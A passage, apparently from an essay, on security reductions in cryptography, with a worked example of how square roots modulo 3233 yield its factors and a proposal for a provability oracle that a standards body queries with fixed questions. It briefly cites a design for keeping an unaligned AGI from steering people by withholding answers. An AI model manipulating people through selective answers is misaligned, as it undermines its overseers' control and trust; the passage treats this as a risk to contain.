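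1. Pick a number, say 100. Its square leaves a remainder of 301.
2. Give the machine 301 and ask for a number whose square leaves that remainder. There are four: 100, 1425, 1808 and 3133.
3. If the answer is 1425, subtract 100 to get 1325, which is 25 × 53. Euclid's algorithm then finds the factor that 1325 shares with 3233, which is 53.

The machine's answer can't depend on which number the user started with, so half the time it leads to the factors, and otherwise the user tries again. Breaking the scheme is therefore about as hard as factoring. Nobody has proved the same for RSA. A mathematics-only AI that found such proofs for more schemes would let cryptographers concentrate on testing a few hard problems instead of each scheme separately.

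Proving reductions is safer than looking for attacks, but the two aren't completely separate. Someone trying to prove a scheme secure may discover why it isn't, and Mythos 5 found an attack that exposed the error in KINDI's published security proof.

The provability oracle might still be useful for this work. A standards body could fix its questions in advance, asking only whether particular schemes have the security proofs their designers want. A "yes" would give people more reason to trust a scheme without giving anyone an attack. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* also suggests committing to questions in advance, though its purpose is to stop an AI from steering people by withholding answers. Here, the commitment would stop users from choosing questions that reveal someone's key. If the oracle found no proof, the designers would know to examine the scheme more closely, but so would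 anyone else who learned the result.
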